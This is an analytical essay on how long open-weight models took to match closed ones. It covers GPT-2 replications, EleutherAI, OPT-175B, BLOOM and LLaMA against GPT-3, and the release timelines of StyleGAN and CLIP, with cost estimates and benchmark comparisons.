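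The Brown group succeeded two months later. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students with no experience in language modelling, led the work. They adapted GROVER's code, kept most of its settings and collected their own training data from links on Reddit, as OpenAI had done. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets and put the cost of one training run at about $50,000 at cloud prices, although Google again provided the computing. The group published the weights in August.

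If the students' results are right, an open-weight model reached the level of the full GPT-2 about six months after GPT-2 was announced, and about three months before OpenAI released the full model in November. The evidence comes from the students themselves, but Solaiman and colleagues also describe the model as similar to GPT-2. The training data, which the students published as OpenWebText, attracted new interest when chatbots became popular, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

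### Why withholding stopped working

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the model even if OpenAI didn't release it.

OpenAI had already published much of what Leahy and the Brown students needed. Its paper described the model's design and the source of the training data. OpenAI had also released the smaller versions with the program that converts text into units the model can process, and the Brown students used that program for their own model. GROVER's developers had published suitable training code. The main remaining obstacle was the cost of computing, which Google covered for both.

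A cost of $50,000 would stop most amateurs, but not a government or a large criminal group. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected staged release to affect mainly people with few or moderate skills and resources. But those people no longer need to train a model once somebody else publishes one. Leahy, Hugging Face and the GROVER team all held back their largest models at some point in 2019, but the Brown students published theirs, which was enough to remove the need for training. When many people can each take a step alone, the one most willing to take it decides for everyone, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse.

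A developer in OpenAI's position therefore needs to know how close others are to building a similar model. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories would soon have one, and afterwards it could seldom learn how far the replications had got. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories set up ways to share this information.

GPT-2 was relatively easy to replicate because its method was public and its training was fairly cheap. By the same reasoning, when a model costs millions of dollars to train, its developer has more time before others replicate it.

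### The frontier in November 2019

The full GPT-2 was behind the frontier by the time OpenAI released it. NVIDIA had already used its Megatron-LM software to train a model of the same type with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as GPT-2. NVIDIA published the software but not the model's weights.

In October 2019, Google published the weights of T5, including a version with 11 billion parameters. T5 turns one text into another, such as a question into an answer or an article into a summary, so its size alone does not show whether it could write fake news better than GPT-2. Salesforce had also published CTRL, a text generator slightly larger than GPT-2 that users could steer towards a particular style or subject.

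OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger language models since August. By then, keeping the full GPT-2 private would have offered very little protection. OpenAI continued its staged release partly to give the field an example of the complete process.

### What GPT-2 costs to reproduce now

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has since brought the cost of training a GPT-2-level model below $100. In his nanochat project, he measures ability by the CORE score, an average over 22 tests, on which the full GPT-2 scores 0.2565. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI paid about $43,000 for the original training run, which is close to the Brown group's figure.

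| Date | Training run | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 168 hours on 32 Google TPU v3 chips | About $43,000 |
| 2024 | Karpathy's reproduction of the full GPT-2 | 24 hours on 8 NVIDIA H100 chips | $672 |
| January 2026 | nanochat, with a higher CORE score than GPT-2 | 3.04 hours on 8 H100 chips | About $73 |
| By March 2026 | nanochat, with a CORE score of 0.2626 | 1.65 hours on 8 H100 chips | Under $50 |

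The 2024 figure comes from 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The latest figure comes from Apidog, a software company, and is less certain than the January figure, which Willison quotes from Karpathy. The two are consistent, because at January's price of about $24 an hour, 1.65 hours would cost $40.

The cost of training GPT-2 fell about 600-fold from 2019 to January 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. People also cite a lower figure of $20, but that is for the smallest version. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how that version was trained with Karpathy's software.

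Better chips explain only part of the fall. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy also credits faster software, better training methods and better data. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes gains made without new hardware in a public contest to train a model to the level of the smallest GPT-2. The training time on eight H100 chips fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes and 20 seconds in 2025, a 19-fold improvement. By April 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had counted four recent records credited to AI agents (METR, 2026).

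These prices cover a single successful run by people who already know what works. They leave out failed experiments and the labour of the many contributors who improved the code. Most people would also have to rent the chips. The developer of *nanochat d24 base champion* tried to train a comparable model on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, and the model reached about 59% of GPT-2's CORE score.

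## GPT-3 and the attempts to match it: EleutherAI and Meta's OPT

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. A group of volunteers called EleutherAI spent a year and a half trying to match GPT-3, but their largest model was only about a ninth of its size. Meta's OPT-175B followed 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. It was comparable to GPT-3, and researchers could download it on request. BLOOM, a comparable model that anyone could download, came between 25 and 26 months after the paper, and LLaMA, which was clearly better than GPT-3, came about 33 months after it.

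### What a rival had to match

GPT-3 predicts the next piece of a text, as GPT-2 does, but it has 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb gives the computing this took:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

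GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in the user's request, without fine-tuning. A test is called zero-shot if the request contains no examples, one-shot if it contains one and few-shot if it contains several. A rival could match GPT-3 in one of these settings and trail it in another.

OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-3 and sold access to some of them. One of these, Curie, was a more modest target for groups trying to match OpenAI's models. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) assume that Curie has 6.7 billion weights and that Davinci is the full model, although OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes.

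OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's design and main training settings, but the company did not release the training data or the software. A rival had to assemble both, and find the chips and people who knew how to use them.

### EleutherAI's models

EleutherAI formed on the chat service Discord in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe its early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join, and nobody was paid. One founder, Connor Leahy, still had the free Google computing he had used to replicate GPT-2.

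| Date | Release | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2021 | The Pile, a training dataset | 825 gibibytes of text |
| 21 March 2021 | GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights |
| June 2021 | GPT-J-6B | 6 billion weights |
| 9 February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion weights |

The Pile combines 22 sources, including scientific papers, web pages, books, film subtitles and computer code. The day after releasing the dataset, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would supply the chips for a model on the scale of GPT-3. Instead of paying, the volunteers promised to thank CoreWeave publicly, make the model cheaper to run and publish the weights, according to EleutherAI's (2021) history of its first year.

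The volunteers regarded the two GPT-Neo models as practice and left the finished weights on their hard drives for several months. They were surprised by how many people wanted them. GPT-J-6B followed that June, and EleutherAI claimed that it performed about as well as Curie. Hugging Face's *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the download page for the later model, has scores for both:

| Test | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 Curie |
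|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, supplying the last word of a passage | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| SciQ, science questions | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| ARC Challenge, harder science questions | 34.0% | 33.4% |

Curie leads on four of the five tests, but only the difference on TriviaQA is clearly larger than chance would explain, so the claim was close to the truth. OpenAI had described a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights in May 2020, and an open-weight model of this size followed about a year later. The full GPT-3 had 26 times as many weights.

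EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 NVIDIA A100 chips. The volunteers had planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, but they continued into a second because the model was still improving. The batch size and number of steps that Black and colleagues report imply about 472 billion tokens, or about 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. EleutherAI's later history gives 400 billion tokens, which would mean 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Both estimates are less than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute.

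GPT-NeoX-20B scored about as well as its size would suggest. According to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources 20 Billion Parameter AI Language Model GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), its accuracy on common language tests fell between Curie's and Davinci's. It did better than the full GPT-3 on the MATH benchmark when the prompt contained one example. Black and colleagues suspected that its strength in arithmetic came from the many equations in the Pile, and warned against taking that strength as a sign of better reasoning.

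GPT-NeoX-20B also beat GPT-3 on a broad test of academic knowledge with five examples in each request. That result deserves more caution because the volunteers could not afford to run the test on GPT-3 and used scores published by another research group. The volunteers later found that small changes in procedure could alter such scores greatly. Checking whether a model prefers the full text of the right answer, instead of the letter beside it, raises accuracy by about as much as going from a model with 6.7 billion weights to one with 175 billion.

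EleutherAI (2022) released GPT-NeoX-20B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. It was then the largest language model of its kind that anyone could download, but still fell well short of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described 20 months earlier.

### EleutherAI's case for release

Leahy had withheld his GPT-2 model in 2019 out of respect for other people's safety concerns. EleutherAI, which he helped found, released much stronger models, and its members said they did so for the sake of safety. They explain their reasons most fully in *Why Release a Large Language Model*.

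EleutherAI's main argument was that some safety research, such as studying how a model produces its answers, requires the weights. Small models are a poor substitute for large ones because some abilities, such as learning from examples in the request, become noticeable only in large models. GPT-3 had already been in use without causing a catastrophe, and the group concluded that models of this size were safe enough to study openly. But it said it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

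EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published its paper. The paper had shown that a simple design would keep improving with more data and computing, and any rich organisation could act on that. EleutherAI expected a small number of powerful actors to cause nearly all the harm from such models, and believed that withholding weights would not stop them. Black and colleagues added that people who wanted to keep the models from the public were not proposing to give them up themselves.

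Finally, the group compared language models to Photoshop, as some critics of OpenAI had done in 2019. It thought society would have to learn to cope with machine-written text. It also thought that keeping models behind a commercial API gave a false sense of security, while troll farms and recommendation algorithms did more harm.

The argument about OpenAI's paper is partly right. Rethink Priorities studied how GPT-3 spread and concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the staff, data and chips to build such a model, and mainly lacked the knowledge that it would be worth the cost. Once they saw GPT-3, they built their own. EleutherAI went further and wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could, but its volunteers never built one. The 99% figure is a guess, as is the group's claim about who would cause the harm.

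The research argument has better evidence. Black and colleagues list studies that relied on earlier public releases, covering memorisation, bias and the inner workings of models. But demand depended on what was offered. EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, so that researchers could study how a model changes during training, and at first received no serious requests. In December 2022 it published Pythia, a set of smaller models designed for that purpose, and two papers cited them within a week.

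### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion weights

EleutherAI's agreement with CoreWeave was for a model on the scale of GPT-3, and by mid-2021 its volunteers had software that could train one with 175 billion weights. They instead trained one with 20 billion. The two competing explanations are that they lacked the chips and that they had become reluctant to speed up a race towards more powerful AI.

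The records from the time support the first. A worldwide chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's cluster by months, and in 2021 the group repeatedly told its followers that it was waiting for hardware. Black and colleagues measured 117 trillion operations a second on each chip, so the 96 chips in the cluster it finally received performed about 1.12 × 10^16 together. At that speed, GPT-NeoX-20B needed at least 58 days. A run with GPT-3's training compute would have taken about 325 days without interruption.

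Even with more chips, EleutherAI might not have matched GPT-3. Sid Black, who led the work, later estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skills. Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities study, thought this too optimistic because a larger training run would have brought problems the team had not yet faced. He still gave the team a better than 20% chance of building a GPT-3-like model by February 2022 if it had had the necessary computing power from the start.

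The evidence for reluctance is weaker. Black and colleagues acknowledged that their release might speed up work on more capable models, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. Leahy left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company that launched in March 2022. EleutherAI joked in its history that he wanted employees he could require to keep dangerous ideas secret. By then GPT-NeoX-20B, which Leahy co-authored, was already public. His change of view therefore cannot explain why the model had 20 billion weights, but it may help explain why no larger one followed.

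Several leading members also took paid jobs elsewhere, and the remaining volunteers had less reason to build a successor because other organisations had begun to publish larger models. By December 2022, five freely available language models were larger than GPT-NeoX-20B, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI decided that it no longer needed to train such models to give researchers access to them, and turned to studying how they work.

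### How Meta trained OPT-175B

Meta had enough chips to train a model as large as GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models that Meta built to match GPT-3 in size and performance, so that outside researchers could study models of this kind. The largest, OPT-175B, has as many weights as GPT-3, and Meta copied most of the design and settings from OpenAI's paper. The training text included parts of EleutherAI's Pile, along with news stories, books and Reddit conversations.

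Meta used 992 A100 chips, each with twice the memory of EleutherAI's, and reached 147 trillion operations a second on each. At that speed, a run with the compute of GPT-3 would take 25 days if nothing went wrong, but Meta's training took about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. After each failure, the run resumed from the last saved copy of the model, losing the work done since then.

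The training was also unstable. At several points the model's prediction errors suddenly grew. The engineers learned to go back to an earlier saved copy and reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. They could not have learned from OpenAI's paper when to make such changes. Meta published its logbook of the run with its code, so later teams could read about the problems they were likely to meet.

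### How close OPT-175B came to GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with GPT-3 on 16 standard tests of language and reasoning, using OpenAI's published prompts. When the prompts included no examples, the models scored about the same on ten tests, and OPT did worse on three. On the other three, scores moved erratically as the models grew, probably because the tests were small, with only 56 questions in one of them.

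The results with examples in the prompt are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe the average performance as similar in the text, but write in the caption to the chart of averages that OPT lags behind GPT-3. They left two tests out of the averages because one systematically favoured GPT-3 and the other OPT. For the first, MultiRC, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when they tested GPT-3 themselves through the API. Some of the apparent differences between the two models may therefore come from how the two companies ran the tests.

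OPT-175B was better than Davinci at recognising hate speech, perhaps because its training data contained so much unmoderated discussion. But its stereotyped preferences were as strong as Davinci's or stronger in eight of nine categories, and weaker only for religion.

Across the 14 tests for which Cottier had scores for both models, OPT-175B was on average about 2% less accurate than GPT-3. But readers of his study told him that practitioners often found OPT much worse than GPT-3 in actual use, and that some preferred GPT-NeoX-20B. Since 2020, OpenAI had improved the GPT-3 models it sold, so some of these users may have been comparing OPT with a stronger model than the one Meta had set out to match. Their reports are informal, but they are a reason to doubt that OPT was as close to GPT-3 in usefulness as it was on benchmarks.

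Meta also limited access to OPT. Anyone could download the smaller models, with up to 66 billion weights, but people had to apply for the full model. Meta accepted researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could obtain the full model this way.

### What held the copies back

Rethink Priorities based its conclusions on case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, together with interviews or correspondence with about 30 experts. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its weights for every token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-NeoX-20B falls short of that threshold, and he counted it as an unsuccessful attempt at replication. He estimated what the original and Meta's copy had cost, with 90% intervals in brackets:

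| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run fell by a factor of about seven in two years. Much of the saving came from hardware, because the A100 chip can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Meta could also use published methods and free software that did not exist when OpenAI began. In both cases, computing for the whole project cost roughly four times as much as the final run. The second row is the better guide to what a newcomer needs, since few teams succeed at the first attempt.

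The main obstacle was the cost of computing. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost far less, about $660,000. He was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million, either alone or in partnership with a university or state body, and that none came from a university or volunteer group alone.

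Expertise was the next obstacle, though money could partly make up for a lack of it. Cottier thought that with about $2 million for computing, only the three to seven best laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because almost everything had to work the first time. With about $10 million, a team of four with two years' combined full-time experience in training large models might have succeeded, because it could afford mistakes. That estimate covers all computing, so Meta's $6 million falls between the two cases.

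Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up efforts to copy it, followed by sponsored computing and free software. Sponsorship made the public models possible. CoreWeave paid for EleutherAI's chips, and French research agencies provided computing worth €3 million for BLOOM. EleutherAI, Meta and the BLOOM team all built on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software.

The lack of access to OpenAI's code and data accounts for well under a year of the delay, even at the upper end of Cottier's rough estimates. His best guess was that the lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months and OPT-175B by two weeks, and that the lack of a suitable dataset delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. He also estimated that EleutherAI saved about a month of experiments by copying its main settings from OpenAI's paper.

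For about eleven of the 23 months, organisations other than OpenAI were able to build a model like GPT-3 but unwilling to share it widely. They began announcing these models in May 2021, a year after OpenAI's paper. Cottier found nine that preceded OPT-175B, from companies including Google, DeepMind and the South Korean firm Naver, and none of the developers made the weights widely available. Some developers wanted to protect a commercial advantage, and Google and DeepMind also cited the risk of misuse.

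Cottier reported medium to high confidence in his account of these events and low to medium confidence in his predictions. Many of his estimates could be several times too high or too low, and all nine cases involve similar language models from a short period. His ranking of the obstacles is more reliable than his dollar figures, because computing remains the largest expense across nearly the whole range of his estimates.

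### The lag under three standards

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. How long open-weight models took to catch up depends on what counts as catching up.

| Standard | Model | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable to GPT-3, on request | OPT-175B | Early May 2022 | 23 months |
| Comparable to GPT-3, for anyone | BLOOM | 12 July 2022 | 25 to 26 months |
| Clearly better than GPT-3, in public hands | LLaMA | Early March 2023, by a leak | 33 months |

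The 23-month figure depends on treating OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3. Rethink Priorities counted a model as a replication if it was trained from scratch with the same design and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks, and OPT-175B only just qualified. Cottier called the threshold somewhat arbitrary and had chosen it partly because Meta described the two models as comparable. After readers told him how OPT performed in practice, he wrote that if he were starting again, he probably would not count it as a successful replication. On that view, nobody had replicated GPT-3 by the end of his study, and 23 months is how long it took for a somewhat weaker model of the same size to appear.

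The BigScience collaboration released BLOOM's 176 billion weights for anyone to download without applying, under a licence that restricts harmful uses. The model is similar to GPT-3 but was not meant as a copy. BigScience trained it on 46 human languages, whereas GPT-3's training text was mostly English. A researcher in Lagos or Jakarta may have found BLOOM more useful than GPT-3, but its size alone does not show that it was as good in English.

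For people with the skills to run it, BLOOM was also cheaper than OpenAI's API. Cottier estimated that one copy could produce 150 million words in a day for $240 of rented computing, while as much text from the API would have cost $4,000. He thought a very good computer science graduate with some training in the field could set it up within three months. He estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run a GPT-3-like model independently, far more than had built one.

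In August 2022, Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, announced GLM-130B. Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, but his study describes the model in one place as available to anyone and in another as requiring approval. If approval was required, GLM-130B was a better match for GPT-3 than OPT-175B but came three months later, and unlike BLOOM it was not open for anyone to download. Cottier was 90% confident that on 15 November 2022, almost 30 months after OpenAI's paper, no model was both uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and free for anyone to download.

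Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. It had trained that version on a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. By the rule of thumb, this took about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of what GPT-3 took. OpenAI had trained a very large model on relatively little text, and researchers had since learned that smaller models trained on more text gave better results for the same amount of compute.

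Meta offered LLaMA only to researchers who applied, and it did not allow commercial use. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and copies spread quickly. Despite Meta's terms, anyone could now obtain a model clearly better than the original GPT-3, 33 months after OpenAI published its paper. OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month, so the frontier was already well beyond the level that open-weight models had just passed.

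Strictly, 33 months is an upper limit on how long it took to match GPT-3, because it measures the time until a model had surpassed GPT-3 beyond reasonable doubt. The choice of standard therefore changes the answer by ten months, and the choice of starting point matters too. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published its paper four months earlier, and that it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Counting from that earlier date, the lag was about 27 months for OPT-175B and 37 for the leaked LLaMA.

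## StyleGAN, CLIP and Whisper: images and speech

Nvidia and OpenAI published the weights of StyleGAN, CLIP and Whisper, so nobody had to rebuild these models to use them, as EleutherAI and Meta had to do with GPT-3 because OpenAI withheld its weights. Nvidia released each generation of StyleGAN, which generates faces, within about four months of the paper. OpenAI released Whisper, which transcribes speech, on the day it announced the model. It released only small versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, on the day of the announcement, and released the best version 15 months later. Google kept its stronger rivals to CLIP closed, and open-weight models took more than three years to come close to their scores on the usual test.

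### StyleGAN

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real photographs or generated ones. The training algorithm adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the generated images are hard to distinguish from photographs. In StyleGAN, each layer of the generator receives its own set of numbers, called a "style". Styles in the early layers control the pose and shape of the face, while those in the later layers control details such as hair colour. A user can therefore combine the pose of one generated face with the colouring of another.

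Nvidia improved the model three times. StyleGAN2 removed blemishes that had made many of the first model's images recognizable as generated. StyleGAN2-ADA could learn from a few thousand pictures, far fewer than earlier versions needed. StyleGAN3 corrected a fault that made hair and skin texture seem to stick to the screen when a face moved.

| Generation | Paper | Code and weights | Delay | Licence |
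|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | February 2019 | About 2 months | Creative Commons, non-commercial |
| StyleGAN2 | December 2019 | By 5 February 2020 | At most 2 months | Nvidia's own, non-commercial |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | June 2020 | October 2020 | About 4 months | Nvidia's own, non-commercial |
| StyleGAN3 | 23 June 2021 | 12 October 2021 | 3.6 months | Nvidia's own, non-commercial |

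The release date of StyleGAN2 is the least certain. In Ecosyste.ms, a public index of software, the entry *StyleGAN* says Nvidia created the first model's online repository on 4 February 2019. The entry *StyleGAN2* gives 26 November 2019 for the second, before the paper appeared. A developer can create a repository in private and open it later, so these are only the earliest dates the code could have been released.

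The delays in the table also show how far the released models trailed the frontier, at least for faces. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), Nvidia's paper on StyleGAN2, claims the best results to date in generating images without text or labels to guide the model. Nvidia published the first StyleGAN model in full in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2 and began releasing it in stages.

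Under Nvidia's standard licence terms, a company that wanted to sell generated portraits could not lawfully use any of the four models, so for that company the lag continued after the release. The terms did not prevent people from generating faces for fake accounts.

### The first misuse of generated faces

In June 2019, four months after Nvidia released StyleGAN, the Associated Press reported on a LinkedIn profile under the name Katie Jones that had connected with people in Washington's foreign policy circles. Experts judged that a GAN had generated the profile photo and suspected that the account was used for spying.

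On 20 December 2019, ten and a half months after the release, Facebook announced that it had removed more than 600 accounts connected with a media outlet called The BL. Many of them spread messages supporting President Trump. Researchers at the analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found generated profile pictures on many of the accounts. It was the first documented case of generated faces being used on a large scale in an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion, often through accounts that hide who runs them.

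Both intervals are upper limits, because the accounts were active before anyone exposed them. Neither case proves that the operators used StyleGAN, although it was the best-known source of such faces. They would not have needed to download it, because a website called This Person Does Not Exist had shown each visitor a new StyleGAN face since February 2019. Its creator could build the site because Nvidia had published the weights, and the site let people with no technical skill get as many faces as they liked.

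OpenAI monitored GPT-2 for misuse for nine months and found no working attempts. Nine months of similar monitoring for StyleGAN would have ended in early November 2019, late enough to catch the LinkedIn profile but too early to catch the Facebook network, which became public in December. Nine months can therefore be too short even for a model that is much easier to misuse than GPT-2.

The release also helped investigators trace generated images. One change in StyleGAN2 made the generator easier to invert, that is, to search for the input that would produce a given picture. If the search finds an input that reproduces a suspicious portrait almost exactly, the portrait very probably came from that generator, because reconstructions of real photographs differ visibly from the originals. According to *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, images can be reliably attributed to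 a particular network this way. An investigator needs the weights to do it, which supports the argument in the GPT-2 dispute that defenders benefit from release. But the method can link a picture only to a network the investigator has, so someone making fake portraits can avoid it by training a new one.

### How CLIP works and when OpenAI released it

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images and their captions from the internet, so that an image and its own caption produce similar lists. During training, the model receives a batch of image-caption pairs and compares every image with every caption. It converts the similarities into probabilities:

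p(caption j | image i) = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ sets how strongly the model favours the closest match. The sum runs over all captions in the batch. Training raises the probability of the correct caption for each image, and likewise the probability of the correct image for each caption.

A user can then sort pictures into categories that CLIP was not specifically trained to recognize. The user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a snake", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the picture. In an example with 100 categories on OpenAI's software page, *CLIP*, the model gives a picture of a snake a 65% probability for "snake" and 12% for "turtle".

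This is called zero-shot classification. The usual test is ImageNet, in which a model must assign 50,000 photographs to 1,000 categories. Earlier models learned the task from 1.28 million labelled examples. OpenAI found that CLIP could match ResNet-50, a well-known earlier model, without using any of those examples.

OpenAI announced CLIP on 5 January 2021 and released it in stages over the next 15 months. The right-hand column shows the figure OpenAI reported for the best version available at each date.

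| Released | Versions | Best zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50, ViT-B/32 | 63.2% |
| March 2021 | RN101, RN50x4 | 65.8% |
| July 2021 | RN50x16, ViT-B/16 | 70.5% |
| January 2022 | RN50x64, ViT-L/14 | 75.3% |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14@336px | 76.2% |

Names beginning with RN refer to an older image network, and names beginning with ViT refer to a newer one, the vision transformer. The last version takes larger pictures, 336 pixels across instead of 224. It produced the best results in OpenAI's paper, but the file history in Hugging Face's *clip-vit-large-patch14-336* begins on 22 April 2022, 472 days after the announcement.

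OpenAI in effect released CLIP in stages, as it had GPT-2, but took almost twice as long. People often describe CLIP as released at once, but only the method and two versions of the model came out in January 2021. The better of those two was 13 percentage points behind the model OpenAI was reporting on.

### CLIP's closed and open rivals

Google announced a similar model, ALIGN, in February 2021. It trained ALIGN on more than a billion images with less careful filtering and reported an ImageNet accuracy of 76.4%, just above CLIP's. Google reported much better results with BASIC that November and with CoCa in May 2022. It did not publish the weights of any of the three models.

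The main open effort came from LAION, a non-profit group that collects public training data. Its members helped build OpenCLIP, a free program for training models like CLIP, and used it to train a series of them. Large companies later published stronger models. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's model and compares it with Google's closed models and with SigLIP 2, which Google released openly in February 2025.

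| Date | Model | Developer | Weights | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | CLIP, best version | OpenAI | Closed until April 2022 | 76.2% |
| February 2021 | ALIGN | Google | Closed | 76.4% |
| November 2021 | BASIC | Google | Closed | 85.7% |
| May 2022 | CoCa | Google | Closed | 86.3% |
| September 2022 | OpenCLIP H/14 | LAION | Open | 78.0% |
| January 2023 | OpenCLIP G/14 | LAION | Open | 80.1% |
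| Late 2023 | DFN H/14 | Apple | Open | 84.4% |
| February 2025 | SigLIP 2 | Google | Open | 85.0% |
| April 2025 | Perception Encoder | Meta | Open | 85.4% |

At 76.2% accuracy, the lag was 15 and a half months, the time between OpenAI's announcement of CLIP and its release of the same version. If OpenAI had kept that version closed, the first open-weight model to exceed 76.2% would have been LAION's H/14, 20 months after the announcement. Releasing it therefore shortened the lag at this level by about five months.

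Closed models passed 80% zero-shot accuracy in November 2021. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) announced the first open-weight model to do so 14 months later, on 24 January 2023. The lag at 85% was 39 months, from BASIC to SigLIP 2. By April 2026, no open-weight model had matched BASIC's 85.7%, and the lag at that level had passed four years. The best open-weight model listed in the OpenCLIP documentation on Mintlify that month was Meta's, at 85.4%.

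A lag of "a year or two" fits the first two levels but is far too short for the others. The long lags partly reflect how Google trained its models, however. CoCa was trained on captions that Google made from the labels in JFT-3B, an internal collection of about three billion images. Wortsman points out that 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories have a counterpart among those labels, so CoCa was trained on something close to the test. Bolya and colleagues also think it likely that JFT-3B was tuned for ImageNet.

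Other tests give shorter lags. In one, a model must find the picture that matches a caption in the MS COCO collection, and it succeeds if that picture is among its first five choices. LAION's open-weight G/14 succeeded 74.9% of the time, less than nine months after the closed model CoCa achieved 74.2%. On a similar test, Flickr30k, G/14 trailed CoCa slightly, with 94.9% against 95.7%.

Bolya and colleagues also average ImageNet with five harder variants of it, including sketches, unusual viewpoints and pictures chosen to mislead. BASIC averages 84.3%, CoCa 85.7%, SigLIP 2 86.2% and Meta's model 86.6%. By this measure, open-weight models overtook CoCa in February 2025, after 33 months. The average is a better guide than ImageNet alone for anyone who needs a model for ordinary pictures, because training on ImageNet-like labels helps less with the variants.

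These figures all measure the lag behind models that Google wrote about. The newest closed model that Bolya and colleagues compared dates from early 2023. Companies have since built image recognition into general assistants and rarely publish the assistants' scores on this test, so it no longer shows where the closed frontier is.

### What LAION needed to catch up

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not its 400 million image-caption pairs. LAION had to collect its own pairs from the web, where many captions have little to do with the picture. According to LAION's *Large Scale OpenCLIP*, it used OpenAI's small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, to discard pairs that did not match. The released weights therefore helped outsiders build CLIP's successors, and LAION would probably have taken longer than 20 months without them.

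The new data were not as good as OpenAI's at first. The OpenCLIP documentation on GitHub lists a score of 75.5% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. A model of the same size that LAION trained on 400 million pairs scored 72.8%, and one trained on about two billion pairs scored 75.3%. LAION thus needed about five times as many pairs to roughly match OpenAI's score, which suggests that OpenAI had chosen its data more carefully.

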